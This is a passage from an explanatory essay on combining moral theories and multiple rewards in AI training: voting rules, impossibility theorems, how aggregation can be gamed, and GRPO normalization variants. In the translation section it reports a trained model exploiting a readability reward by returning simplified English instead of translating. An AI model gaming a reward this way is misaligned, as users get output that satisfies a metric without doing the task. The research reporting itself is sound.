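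Gustafsson concludes that MEC may be the best rule despite its arbitrariness, unless rationality requires being certain of one moral theory. The argument gives designers a reason to care more about keeping the exchange rate constant than about where it came from. A trained variance voting agent keeps the rate constant as long as its credences stay the same. But updating them can change the rate and remove the protection that a constant rate provides, and Gustafsson's cases involve such an update.

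### Lying to the guard for nothing

A learning agent can also do badly on every theory because it mispredicts its own later actions. In the guard problem, the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the large man. Suppose five people are on the track, and under deontology the lie scores −0.5 and the push scores −4. For simplicity, suppose also that the agent adds the scores without normalizing them.

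Under ordinary Q-learning, each theory's Q-values are calculated as if the same theory will control the next step. When the agent reaches the guard, lying scores 4 higher than not lying on the utilitarian Q-values, because they include the net four people saved by a later push. It scores only 0.5 lower on the deontological Q-values, because they are calculated as if no push will follow. The agent lies if 4p is greater than 0.5(1 − p), which means p is above 11%. Pushing then gains 4 on utilitarianism and loses 4 on deontology, so the agent pushes only if p is above 50%.

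If p is between 11% and 50%, the agent lies and then lets the trolley hit five people. Doing nothing from the start would have been better according to deontology and no worse according to utilitarianism. Researchers in multi-agent learning call this mistake the illusion of control. Satisfying Pareto at each step does not prevent it, because the Q-values at the first step are wrong.

When Ecoffet and Lehman trained an agent with Q-learning, it lied without pushing in many cases. With Variance-SARSA, lying gets no utilitarian support unless a push will follow. The agent rarely lied without pushing under Variance-SARSA or Nash voting. Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the remaining cases to unstable training, since the votes have to be very precise when the theories are almost evenly matched.

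### A policy that never settles

Variance-SARSA's spreads depend on which states the agent visits, and therefore on the policy, which the spreads themselves help to set. In the case Ecoffet and Lehman constructed, this circularity keeps the agent from ever settling on a policy.

The agent is evenly split between two theories and first has to go left or right. Each path leads to a second choice, where the theories agree on which option is better but not on how much better it is:

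| | Gap on theory 1 | Gap on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100, in favour of right | 100, in favour of left |
| Second choice after going left | 4 | 20 |
| Second choice after going right | 20 | 4 |

Two options that differ by g have a variance of g²/4. If the agent's current policy is to go left, it faces the first choice and the left-hand second choice equally often, so the average variances are:

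- Theory 1: (2,500 + 4)/2 = 1,252
- Theory 2: (2,500 + 100)/2 = 1,300

Theory 1 has the smaller variance, which gives it slightly more weight, so going right wins the vote at the first choice, by 0.013 to −0.013. Once the agent starts going right, the two variances swap and going left wins, so the policy flips forever.

With these numbers, the flipping occurs only when the credence in theory 1 is between about 49.5% and 50.5%. If the gaps of 20 were 200, it would occur between 31% and 69%. In both cases the cause is the worse option in each second choice, which the agent never takes because it is worse on both theories. As in the doomsday problem, an irrelevant option changes the exchange rate, but here which irrelevant options affect the rate depends on the agent's route.

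Ecoffet and Lehman propose fixing this by letting the policy be random. If the agent goes left half the time, both variances are 1,276 and the vote is a tie, so the policy does not change. They outline an algorithm called Variance-PG, which gradually raises or lowers the probability of each action according to its normalized vote. In this example, the adjustments would move the policy back towards an even split, because going left too often gives more weight to theory 1, which favours going right.

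Ecoffet and Lehman expect Variance-PG to converge in every environment if training is perfect, but they have not tested this. After converging, it should randomize only between actions with equal totals, whereas random dictatorship gives every theory's favourite action a chance of being chosen. A designer could also keep the policy deterministic and fix in advance how much weight each state gets in the spreads. The spreads would then not depend on the agent's route, but the designer would have to justify the weights.

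## Can the rule be gamed?

A rule is manipulable if someone can get a better result by misreporting a theory's scores or by changing how the theories or options are listed. Moral theories cannot lie, and Newberry and Ord point out that whoever imagines a moral parliament could stipulate that its delegates vote honestly. Nobody can stipulate this for the participants in a real system. In Nash voting, each subagent learns to cast whatever votes get the most for its theory, whether or not they are honest. In Variance-SARSA, the program calculates the votes from Q-values, but people who might want a particular theory to win still write the rewards, set the credences, choose the training episodes and, in some designs, supply the moral judgments.

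Neural networks can learn to manipulate votes. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 networks to vote strategically with limited information about the other voters. The Borda count was relatively easy for the networks to manipulate, while instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest option round by round, was harder.

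### The impossibility theorems

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved that very few voting rules have this property. If a rule picks a single option from the voters' rankings without using chance, at least one of these is true:

- A voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.
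- One voter is a dictator, who always gets their favourite of the possible outcomes.
- There are at most two possible outcomes.

"My favourite theory" is strategy-proof because it makes one theory a dictator. Rules that use scores have the same problem. Gibbard also proved, more generally, that among procedures without chance, only trivial ones guarantee each participant a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. This holds for any kind of input, including normalized scores and Nash voting's budgets.

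Adding chance to a rule helps only a little against gaming. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every strategy-proof rule based on rankings is a lottery over procedures that each either depend on a single voter or limit the outcome to a fixed pair of options. Random dictatorship uses only the first kind. A rule using the second kind could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them.

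In the three-option trolley problem with five people on the track and 40% credence in utilitarianism, an agent that draws two options at random and follows the theory with more credence does nothing two times out of three and otherwise switches. Nobody can gain by misreporting a theory's preferences under this rule, but the agent ignores the stakes, and if it draws two terrible options, it has to take one of them.

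Gibbard also showed that, with three or more options, the only rules that can't be gamed and never pick an option every voter ranks below another are lotteries over dictators. If we also require that no other lottery be better for every voter, only outright dictatorship remains. Random dictatorship fails this last requirement in the trolley problem because it averages −3.4 on utilitarianism and −1.6 on deontology, while switching scores −2 and −1.

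The 1977 theorem covers only ranked ballots, so it doesn't apply to rules that combine chance with scores. According to Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, nobody has explicitly described all the strategy-proof rules for voters who maximize expected utility.

### Misreporting the middle option

Normalization prevents the crudest kind of exaggeration, which is to multiply all of a theory's scores by the same number. But it does not stop anyone from moving one option relative to the others. Suppose the person who writes the deontological rewards wants the agent to do nothing, and so scores switching as badly as pushing:

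| | Push | Switch | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology, honest | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Deontology, misreported | −4 | −4 | 0 |

With 40% credence in utilitarianism, these are the totals:

| | Push | Switch | Nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, honest | −0.70 | −0.35 | −0.50 | Switch |
| Range, misreported | −0.70 | −0.80 | −0.50 | Nothing |
| Variance, honest | −1.65 | −0.82 | −1.18 | Switch |
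| Variance, misreported | −1.51 | −1.74 | −1.18 | Nothing |

Scoring switching at −2.1 instead of −1 is a smaller lie that would also work under both methods, and a reviewer might well accept that score as a reasonable reading of deontology.

The lie is risky for someone who does not know the credences. If utilitarianism has 60% credence, honest scores still lead to switching, but the exaggerated scores make the agent push the man, which is the worst outcome under deontology. If the person writing the utilitarian rewards also exaggerates, by scoring switching at −5, the compromise has no support. The option favoured by the theory with more credence then wins, as happens when tactical votes block compromise in Nash voting.

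Bargaining can be manipulated too, but large lies backfire. In one example, the agent uses the Nash bargaining solution, with each theory's worst score as the fallback and, as before, 40% credence in utilitarianism. With honest scores, the agent switches. If deontology's score for switching is misreported as −2 instead of −1, the agent does nothing with 20% probability and otherwise switches, which raises deontology's true average from −1 to −0.8. If the score is misreported as −4, switching no longer looks like a compromise, so the agent pushes with 40% probability and otherwise does nothing, and deontology's true average falls to −1.6.

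### Splitting and merging theories

A designer can also change the outcome without changing any scores, for example by splitting a theory when budgets in Nash voting are proportional to credence and votes have a quadratic cost. In Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley example, splitting deontology in two changes the result from a 55% win for switching to a 54% win for doing nothing.

Splitting a theory with credence c into n equal variants gives it √(nc) votes in total. With 100 variants, a theory with 1% credence casts 1 vote and beats an unsplit rival with 99%, which casts 0.995. Multiplying votes by credence prevents this as long as the variants have the same preferences.

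Someone can game "my favourite theory" by splitting a rival theory into versions so that none of them has the most credence. Splitting does no harm in Newberry and Ord's parliament because the same delegates can still vote together.

Variance normalization rewards supporters for merging their theories. Suppose one theory condemns only killing and another condemns only lying, each has 30% credence, and the two wrongs vary independently across options. When the theories are counted separately, each puts a weight of 0.30 on its own issue. If their supporters present them as a single theory that condemns both wrongs and has 60% credence, its standard deviation is √2 times that of either original theory, so its weight on each issue is 0.6/√2, or 0.42. The supporters gain 41% more influence on both issues without changing their view of either. A designer therefore needs a reason, independent of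 the supporters, for treating a set of moral claims as one theory.

### Adding options to weaken a rival

In the doomsday trolley experiment, an option nobody chose changed the agent's other decisions by accident. Someone could do the same thing on purpose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. He receives four applications:

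| | All animals | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that harms people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments have no chance of funding, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think they should not affect the choice among the other applications. But including the experiments greatly increases the spread of values in the all-animals theory, so normalization shrinks the differences it assigns between the other applications. With equal credences and only the first three applications, Abdullah would fund the disease programme. Under range or variance normalization, adding the rat proposal makes him fund cash transfers instead, so a charity that wants money for cash transfers could gain by submitting the rat proposal itself.

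The Nash rule has the same weakness if the fallback is each theory's worst available score. The rat experiments lower the fallback on the all-animals theory from 10 to −50. Every serious application then counts as a large gain on that theory, so the theory has less influence on the choice.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the fallback, or the spread, using only options that are not worse than another option on every theory. This stops the rat proposal, but the charity could get around it with a small change. Suppose it submits equally cruel research that is worth 10.1 on the humans-only theory, slightly more than cash transfers. No other option is better on both theories, so the filter lets it through:

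| Rule, with equal credences | Three applications | Rat research added | Changed version added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range or variance normalization | Disease | Cash | Cash |
| The same, with the filter | Disease | Disease | Cash |
| Nash, worst-score fallback | Disease | Cash | Cash |
| Nash, random-dictatorship fallback | Disease 78%, leaflets 22% | No change | Cash |

The humans-only theory ranks the changed version first, so the random-dictatorship fallback now includes a 50% chance of funding it. The all-animals theory gives up the disease programme to avoid that. The changed version therefore works as a threat, similar to the blackmail that Bostrom wanted to forbid in the moral parliament, except that an outsider creates this threat by adding an option.

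With a fixed exchange rate, Abdullah would fund the disease programme in every case. MacAskill and colleagues would probably use a fixed rate here, since they consider theories comparable if they differ only over which animals matter morally. For theories that are not comparable, a designer could set the spreads using a reference list of options that applicants cannot add to.

### Draining a rival's budget

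A subagent in Nash voting might also gain by steering the agent towards decisions with high stakes for another theory, so that the other theory's subagent uses up its budget. Ecoffet and Lehman raise this possibility but do not test it.

A subagent could game the rule by bluffing. Suppose utilitarianism has 60% credence and deontology 40%, and votes have an absolute-value cost. Before the trolley problem, the agent faces a choice where one action would be catastrophic according to utilitarianism but harmless according to deontology. The subagents vote at the same time, so the utilitarian one cannot see whether its rival will support that action. To be safe, it has to spend two-thirds of its budget voting against the action, because 0.6 × ⅔ equals the 0.4 that its rival could put behind it. If the deontological subagent spends nothing, it enters the trolley problem with a weight of 0.4 against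 0.2, and wins despite having less credence.

It is unclear how often a subagent could arrange this, since its rival can also vote against entering the situation. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that methods for encouraging cooperation between learning agents might help. Variance voting has no budgets to drain, but its exchange rate depends on the situations the agent visits, so whoever chooses the training episodes can change that rate.

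### When people supply the feedback

Most recent research on strategic behaviour in training concerns people with conflicting preferences, not moral theories. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's comparisons of a model's responses to make the preferred ones more likely. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that RLHF can implicitly combine people's preferences using the Borda count, which gives people a reason to misreport their preferences.

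*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers. Labeller 1 cares only about one quality of a response and labeller 2 only about another. Response A has half a unit of each quality, while response B has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Honest feedback gives A a total of 1 and B a total of 0.75, so the model learns to give A. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second quality as much as labeller 2 likes it, their reports about that quality cancel out. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the model learns to give B instead. Labeller 1 gains a quarter of a unit and labeller 2 loses half a unit.

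A single dishonest labeller can provably make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly in the worst case. A strategy-proof method, which gives labellers no reason to lie, prevents this, but in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare for k labellers, or a tenth for ten labellers. The proof of this limit uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a strategy-proof method with three or more possible outcomes must follow one labeller's preferences, and such a method can fail all the others.

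One proposed method estimates each labeller's preferences separately and takes the median weight for each quality. If three labellers give a quality weights of 2, 5 and 9, the median is 5, and the third labeller can raise their 9 to 900 without changing it. With enough data, labellers have little to gain by lying, and with many labellers the result is close to the best possible. The guarantee requires that the model can vary each quality independently, which it cannot do when choosing between pushing, switching and doing nothing.

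Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that everyone's preferences are weighted sums of known features, and find additional strategy-proof rules. One holds a separate vote on each question the model will face, counting only which answer people prefer, not how strongly. They also show that random dictatorship does not require drawing a dictator, because a designer can usually train a single model whose random answers have the same average effect on each person as the draw would.

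According to one analysis, ordinary RLHF has the same average effect as answering each question by copying a random labeller, provided the training questions match those the model will face. This is strategy-proof if honest labellers always choose the answer they prefer. But a labeller with a mild preference may honestly choose the preferred answer only 60% of the time, and so can gain influence by choosing it every time.

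In theory, the losses from random dictatorship have no upper limit. They are largest when a few people care enormously about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in real data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, because such extreme patterns did not occur. That is encouraging for combining people's preferences, but moral theories can disagree much more sharply about the stakes, as the literature on fanaticism shows.

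Another approach is to pay for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that encourage truthful answers even when nobody can check them. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Paying subagents that represent moral theories would also require a currency that every theory values, which brings back the original problem that the theories have no common unit.

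The research on people does apply directly when a designer takes credences from a survey. Suppose there are two theories, and five people have 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% credence in utilitarianism. The designer uses the average, 44%. If the last two people both claim 100%, the average rises to 58%, and an agent that follows the theory with the highest credence switches to utilitarianism. The median stays at 40%. If people want the agent's credence to be as close as possible to their own, nobody can gain by misreporting when the designer uses the median. With three or more theories, the medians may not add up to 100%, and they are all zero if three people are each certain of a different theory.

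## What does normalization do when language models are trained on several rewards?

Developers of language models also have to combine scores that share no unit. They may use separate rewards for correctness, brevity, safety and readability. These rewards do not represent moral theories, so experiments with them cannot show which normalization rule suits moral uncertainty. But much of the mathematics is the same, and the experiments involve far richer behaviour than the trolley grids.

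### How GRPO compares answers

Most of this work builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Some earlier methods need a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares a model's answers with one another:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt.
2. Each reward function scores every answer, and the program adds up the scores, using any weights the designer has set.
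3. The program subtracts the group's mean total from each answer's total and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Step 3 resembles variance normalization, but it doesn't balance the rewards because it is applied after they have been added together. Dividing every total by the same number leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so a reward with a larger scale still counts for more, as it does when an agent maximizes expected choiceworthiness with arbitrary units.

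Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove how much more it counts. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

σᵢ/σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i and σ is that of the total. In one of their simulations, two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, so σ is √26, or 5.1. The first reward then has a correlation of 0.20 with the advantage and the second 0.98, and training pursues the second almost exclusively.

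MO-GRPO standardizes each reward within the group before adding them up. With K uncorrelated rewards, each one has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage (0.71 for two rewards, 0.58 for three), whatever its original scale. This is a form of equal say in which every reward has the same credence.

Correlated rewards upset the balance. The general formula is

(1 + Zᵢ)/√(K + Y)

where Zᵢ adds up reward i's correlations with the other rewards and Y adds up all the Zᵢ. Suppose two of three rewards check formatting in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.9, and the third measures correctness. The formatting rewards then have a correlation of 0.87 with the advantage, and correctness has only 0.46. Adding a near-duplicate reward is like splitting a moral theory in two and giving each half the full credence.

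### A translator that stopped translating

Ichihara and colleagues tested the methods by training small models to translate English into Japanese. One reward measured the accuracy of the translation and the other how easy the Japanese was to read. Another model, which had no part in the training, then compared each trained model's translations with those of the original. These are the results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

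| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

English text contains no difficult Japanese words, so it gets a high readability score. The GRPO model learned to exploit this by simplifying the English text instead of translating it, and one such output scored 0.99 for readability.

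The same thing happened in Chinese, where 69% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 15% for the original model and 6% for MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for using the wrong language cut GRPO's wrong-language outputs to 1% and raised its win rate to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Normalization therefore helped most when one reward had a loophole. It stopped that reward from dominating training, but fixing the reward helped nearly as much.

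When rewards conflict, giving them equal influence can also keep either from improving much. In a test on general instructions, one reward favoured longer answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised a Qwen model's score on the first from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its score on the second from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost where they started, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter and conflict, though it also means training achieved very little.

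### Losing information in the total

In January 2026 a team at NVIDIA published a similar method with a different justification. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also standardize each reward separately, and then rescale the combined advantages over the whole training batch. Their complaint about GRPO is that it treats different situations alike. Suppose a model writes two answers and each can earn two rewards worth 1 point:

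| Total rewards of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO, before the final rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1 and 1 | −2 and 2 |

In the last row, one answer earns both rewards and the other earns neither, so Liu and colleagues argue that training should respond more strongly.

They also suggest that GDPO can distinguish between answers with equal totals, but it does not do so in one of their examples, where three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. With equal weights, the standardized scores on the two rewards cancel, so GDPO also gives every answer an advantage of zero.

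With more rewards, the claim can hold. Suppose the first two of four answers earn only reward 1, the third earns only reward 2, and the fourth earns only reward 3. Each answer's total is 1, but GDPO gives the first two answers −0.15 and the other two 0.15. Fewer answers earn rewards 2 and 3, so those rewards have a smaller spread and earning one of them counts for more.

*BalCapRL* (2026) studies image captions, but it proves in general that GRPO cannot distinguish between answers with the same weighted total, and that standardizing the rewards before combining them usually can. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the weights were chosen. If a designer set them carefully to express how much each quality is worth, answers with equal totals should tie.

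In practice GDPO did better than GRPO in most of Liu and colleagues' tests. In one, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call external software tools, with a format reward between 0 and 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. These are averages over five training runs:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
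| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The difference in scale may explain the 0%. When all the answers to a prompt are equally correct, their total rewards differ only by the format reward, and dividing by that small spread magnifies those differences. Without the division, differences in format have little effect compared with the much larger correctness reward.

The researchers also trained three models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. On problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, GDPO was 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate than GRPO and exceeded the limit less often. Across all five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of the 15 comparisons, GRPO was slightly more accurate in four, and they tied in one.

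### When the easy reward wins

Both methods had trouble when one reward was much easier to earn than the other. In the mathematics test, the models took about 100 training steps to learn to keep their answers short, and their accuracy fell at first. Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by reducing the weight of the length reward. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit, but lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

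This is partly because GRPO divides by the spread of the total reward. If every answer to a hard question is wrong but some are short, only the length reward varies, so the spread is proportional to the weight on length. Dividing by the spread cancels that weight, and training favours short answers as strongly at a weight of 0.25 as at 1. GDPO applies the weight after standardizing, so the weight still has an effect, but on such a question the correctness reward still doesn't counteract the push towards short answers.

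Liu and colleagues' remedy is a conditional reward, which gives credit for length only if the answer is correct:

| Answer | Separate rewards | Conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

If every answer to a question is wrong, all the totals are now zero, so the question has no effect on training. With GDPO, the larger model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Changing the weight on length also had more predictable effects once the reward was conditional.

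A conditional reward ranks any correct answer above any wrong one, so correctness always takes priority over length. A fixed order is reasonable for those two goals. For moral theories, it would raise the problem Knoks and Slavkovik identified, that the relative importance of two considerations can depend on the situation.

### Narrow and broad normalization again

Standardizing each reward within a prompt is narrow variance normalization if we treat the prompt as a decision and the sampled answers as its options. With two answers, the standardized gap on a reward is always 2, whatever the size of the original gap, as in the two-option trolley problem.

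Suppose a health chatbot writes two answers to each of two questions. Both times answer A is more accurate and answer B is more readable by 1 point. On a question about mixing medicines, the accuracy scores differ by 10. On a question about vitamins, they differ by 0.1. Over all questions, the standard deviation is 3 for accuracy and 0.5 for readability. With equal weights, training favours these answers:

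| | Standardizing within each question | Using the spread over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines: A is more accurate by 10 | Neither | A |
| Vitamins: A is more accurate by 0.1 | Neither | B |

Using the spread over all questions is a form of broad normalization, so the size of the difference in accuracy still counts.

Narrow normalization also makes the comparison between two answers depend on the other answers the model wrote. Suppose answer A beats answer B by 1 point on helpfulness and B beats A by 1 point on safety. With only these two answers, both have an advantage of zero. Then add a third answer that is as unhelpful as B and scores 11 points below B on safety. The third answer correctly gets a strongly negative advantage, but A's advantage rises to 2.0 and B's only to 0.1. This happens because the third answer widens the spread of the safety scores, so the safety difference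 between A and B almost disappears after normalization. The "doomsday" action had the same effect in the trolley experiment, but here the model itself produces the irrelevant option.

A medical chatbot from Alibaba comes close to broad normalization. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the starting model answer a large set of questions before training and recorded the mean and standard deviation of each reward. They used these fixed figures to standardize the rewards throughout training, and limited every standardized score to a fixed range, such as −5 to 5. Fixing the figures stops the exchange rate from shifting as the model learns, which is also the purpose of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' proposal to base the spreads on an agent's prior.

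The resemblance is partial, because Xu and colleagues pass the combined reward to GRPO, which compares answers within each question. The frozen figures determine how the rewards trade off. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question's answers, which prevents questions with large reward differences between answers from affecting training more than questions with small ones.

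Ichihara and colleagues also tried fixed figures in their translation test. These kept the readability reward from dominating almost as well as MO-GRPO did, which suggests to them that a reasonable scale matters more than standardizing within each prompt. They still prefer MO-GRPO because fixed figures require an extra pass through the data and can make training unstable when new texts come from a different domain.

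Frozen normalization statistics can also become outdated as the model improves. If the starting model earns a format reward on 5% of its answers, the standard deviation is 0.22, so earning the reward counts for 4.6 standard deviations. Once the model earns it on 80% of its answers, the standard deviation is 0.40, and the reward would count for only 2.5 if the scale were updated. The designer has to choose between a scale that reflects an earlier model and one that changes during training.

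Xu and colleagues also tried to equalize the rewards more directly. After standardizing them, they used a program that kept adjusting the weights so that each reward contributed the same share of the average total. The model learned formatting quickly, so the program cut the formatting weight and raised the weights on medical reasoning. The model then forgot some of the formatting, the program raised the formatting weight again, and the cycle repeated. Ecoffet and Lehman's agent that never settles has a similar problem.

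The rule that replaced equal contribution gives more weight to rewards that are far below their targets or on which the model looks unreliable, and less to rewards that duplicate others. Physicians compared answers to 100 hard cases without knowing which model wrote them, and found 21 severe errors under the equal-contribution rule and 9 under the new one. Because the new rule changes the weights in three ways at once, the comparison does not show that unequal influence by itself reduced the errors.

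### Should training divide by the spread at all?

GRPO's division also makes prompts whose answers differ only slightly in reward matter as much as prompts whose answers differ greatly. This would happen even if every reward had the right scale. If a model could learn each prompt separately, this would mostly affect the speed of learning. But one model has to answer every prompt, so a change that improves its answers to one can harm its answers to another.

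Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, point out that small differences in reward are often noise. Suppose a reward model gives two equally good answers 0.70 and 0.71. Dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and 1, the same as for scores of 0.1 and 0.9. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, leaving out the division raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on a general-instruction test and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative-writing test. It made little difference in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong and the reward contains no noise.

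Li and colleagues used a single reward for quality here, so their result does not conflict with the 0% for format in Liu and colleagues' test. Leaving out the division helps with a noisy reward, but it does not put several rewards on a common scale.

To combine quality with diversity, Li and colleagues multiply the two rewards instead of adding them. Changing the unit of either reward then doesn't change how the answers rank, as in the Nash bargaining solution. Multiplying worked about as well as adding standardized rewards, and better on one of the tests. But it requires a meaningful zero point, because if an answer's quality score is negative, making the answer more unusual lowers the product.

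Comparing answers within a group can also cancel a reward they share. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) considers a group of two answers that both earn a bonus if they differ. Subtracting the mean removes this bonus, so two different good answers each get an advantage of zero, the same as two copies of one good answer.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the designer's weighted total and changes only what GRPO divides it by. Instead of the standard deviation, it uses the square root of the sum of all the correlations between the rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. With a single reward this divisor is 1, so the advantage is just the difference from the mean, and larger differences have more effect. With several rewards, training takes smaller steps when the rewards rise and fall together.

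They tested the method on coding with seven rewards, whose weights ranged from 0.05 for correct formatting to 0.60 for passing every test. These are the average shares of problems that Qwen models of four sizes solved at the first attempt, over four benchmarks:

| Parameters | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
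| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO performed noticeably better than GRPO only for the largest model. This suggests that standardizing each reward adds little when the rewards are on similar scales and already have sensible weights.

### Using only the ranking

Another response to noisy scores is to ignore their size. Developers usually train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers, so Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that such models are better at judging which answer is better than by how much. Their method ranks the G answers to a prompt and gives them evenly spaced advantages from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst:

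2 − 4(rank − 1)/(G − 1)

This is the answer's Borda score multiplied by 2/(G − 1). With four answers scoring 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, GRPO gives the third answer an advantage of −0.24 because its score is below the average. GOPO gives it 0.67 because it ranks second.

In a summarization test with an 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO matched GRPO's final reward after only 100 training steps. A judge model preferred the GOPO summaries from that step 52% of the time, which is close to a tie. GOPO gives every prompt the same spread of advantages, so it ignores differences in stakes between prompts, as GRPO does.

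Choi and colleagues use only one reward. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count for theories that rank options without measuring the distances between them. To apply the full Borda count across several rewards, a developer would have to rank the answers separately on each reward and add up the weighted results. RLHF can already apply the Borda count to people's preferences earlier, when it learns the reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves this for unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model.

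### Shifting weight to what is left to learn

Standardizing a reward can also give it too much influence once the model earns it almost every time. Suppose a model writes 20 answers, of which 19 have the right format and 8 are correct. The standard deviations are 0.22 for format and 0.49 for correctness, so a mistake in format counts 2.2 times as much as a wrong answer.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, therefore multiply each reward's weight by

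(1 − s)^γ

where s is the average reward in the current batch as a fraction of the maximum possible improvement over the minimum, and γ sets how strong the correction is. If the whole batch has the same proportions as these 20 answers and γ is 0.75, the factor is 0.11 for format and 0.68 for correctness. A wrong answer now counts 2.9 times as much as a mistake in format.

Wang and colleagues compared the new method with GDPO on mathematics problems, and it was more accurate in 12 of 15 comparisons. Its answers also exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of them, though never more than 1.7% of the time. In a separate test with several training runs per method, average accuracy was 33.2% for GRPO, 42.6% for GDPO and 49.9% for the new method. Another method that adjusts its weights during training reached 47.4%. The new method's 2.5-point lead over it may be due to chance, given the variation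 between runs.

The correction is a problem when the designer especially wants to protect the mastered reward. A model that almost always gives safe answers would have a safety reward close to its maximum, so the method would reduce the weight on safety when only rare failures remained. Wang and colleagues note that the method does not guarantee that earlier gains will last. A reward that stays low because it is faulty or impossible to earn also keeps a high weight, even though the model has nothing useful left to learn from it.

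A developer training a language model can check for such problems with a test not used in training. Ichihara and colleagues, for example, used a separate model to evaluate the translations. The weights express the developer's priorities, and the developer can change them if the results look wrong. An agent's credences in moral theories, however, are degrees of belief, and no neutral test can show that one theory has too much influence, because any judgment of the agent's choices would itself depend on moral assumptions.

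## What happens when language models supply or combine the moral judgments?

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the scores for each theory by hand, which is practical for a trolley problem but not for an agent that meets thousands of situations. A language model can read a description of almost any situation and score the options under a named theory. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) was an early proposal to build models on separate ethical theories and aggregate them.

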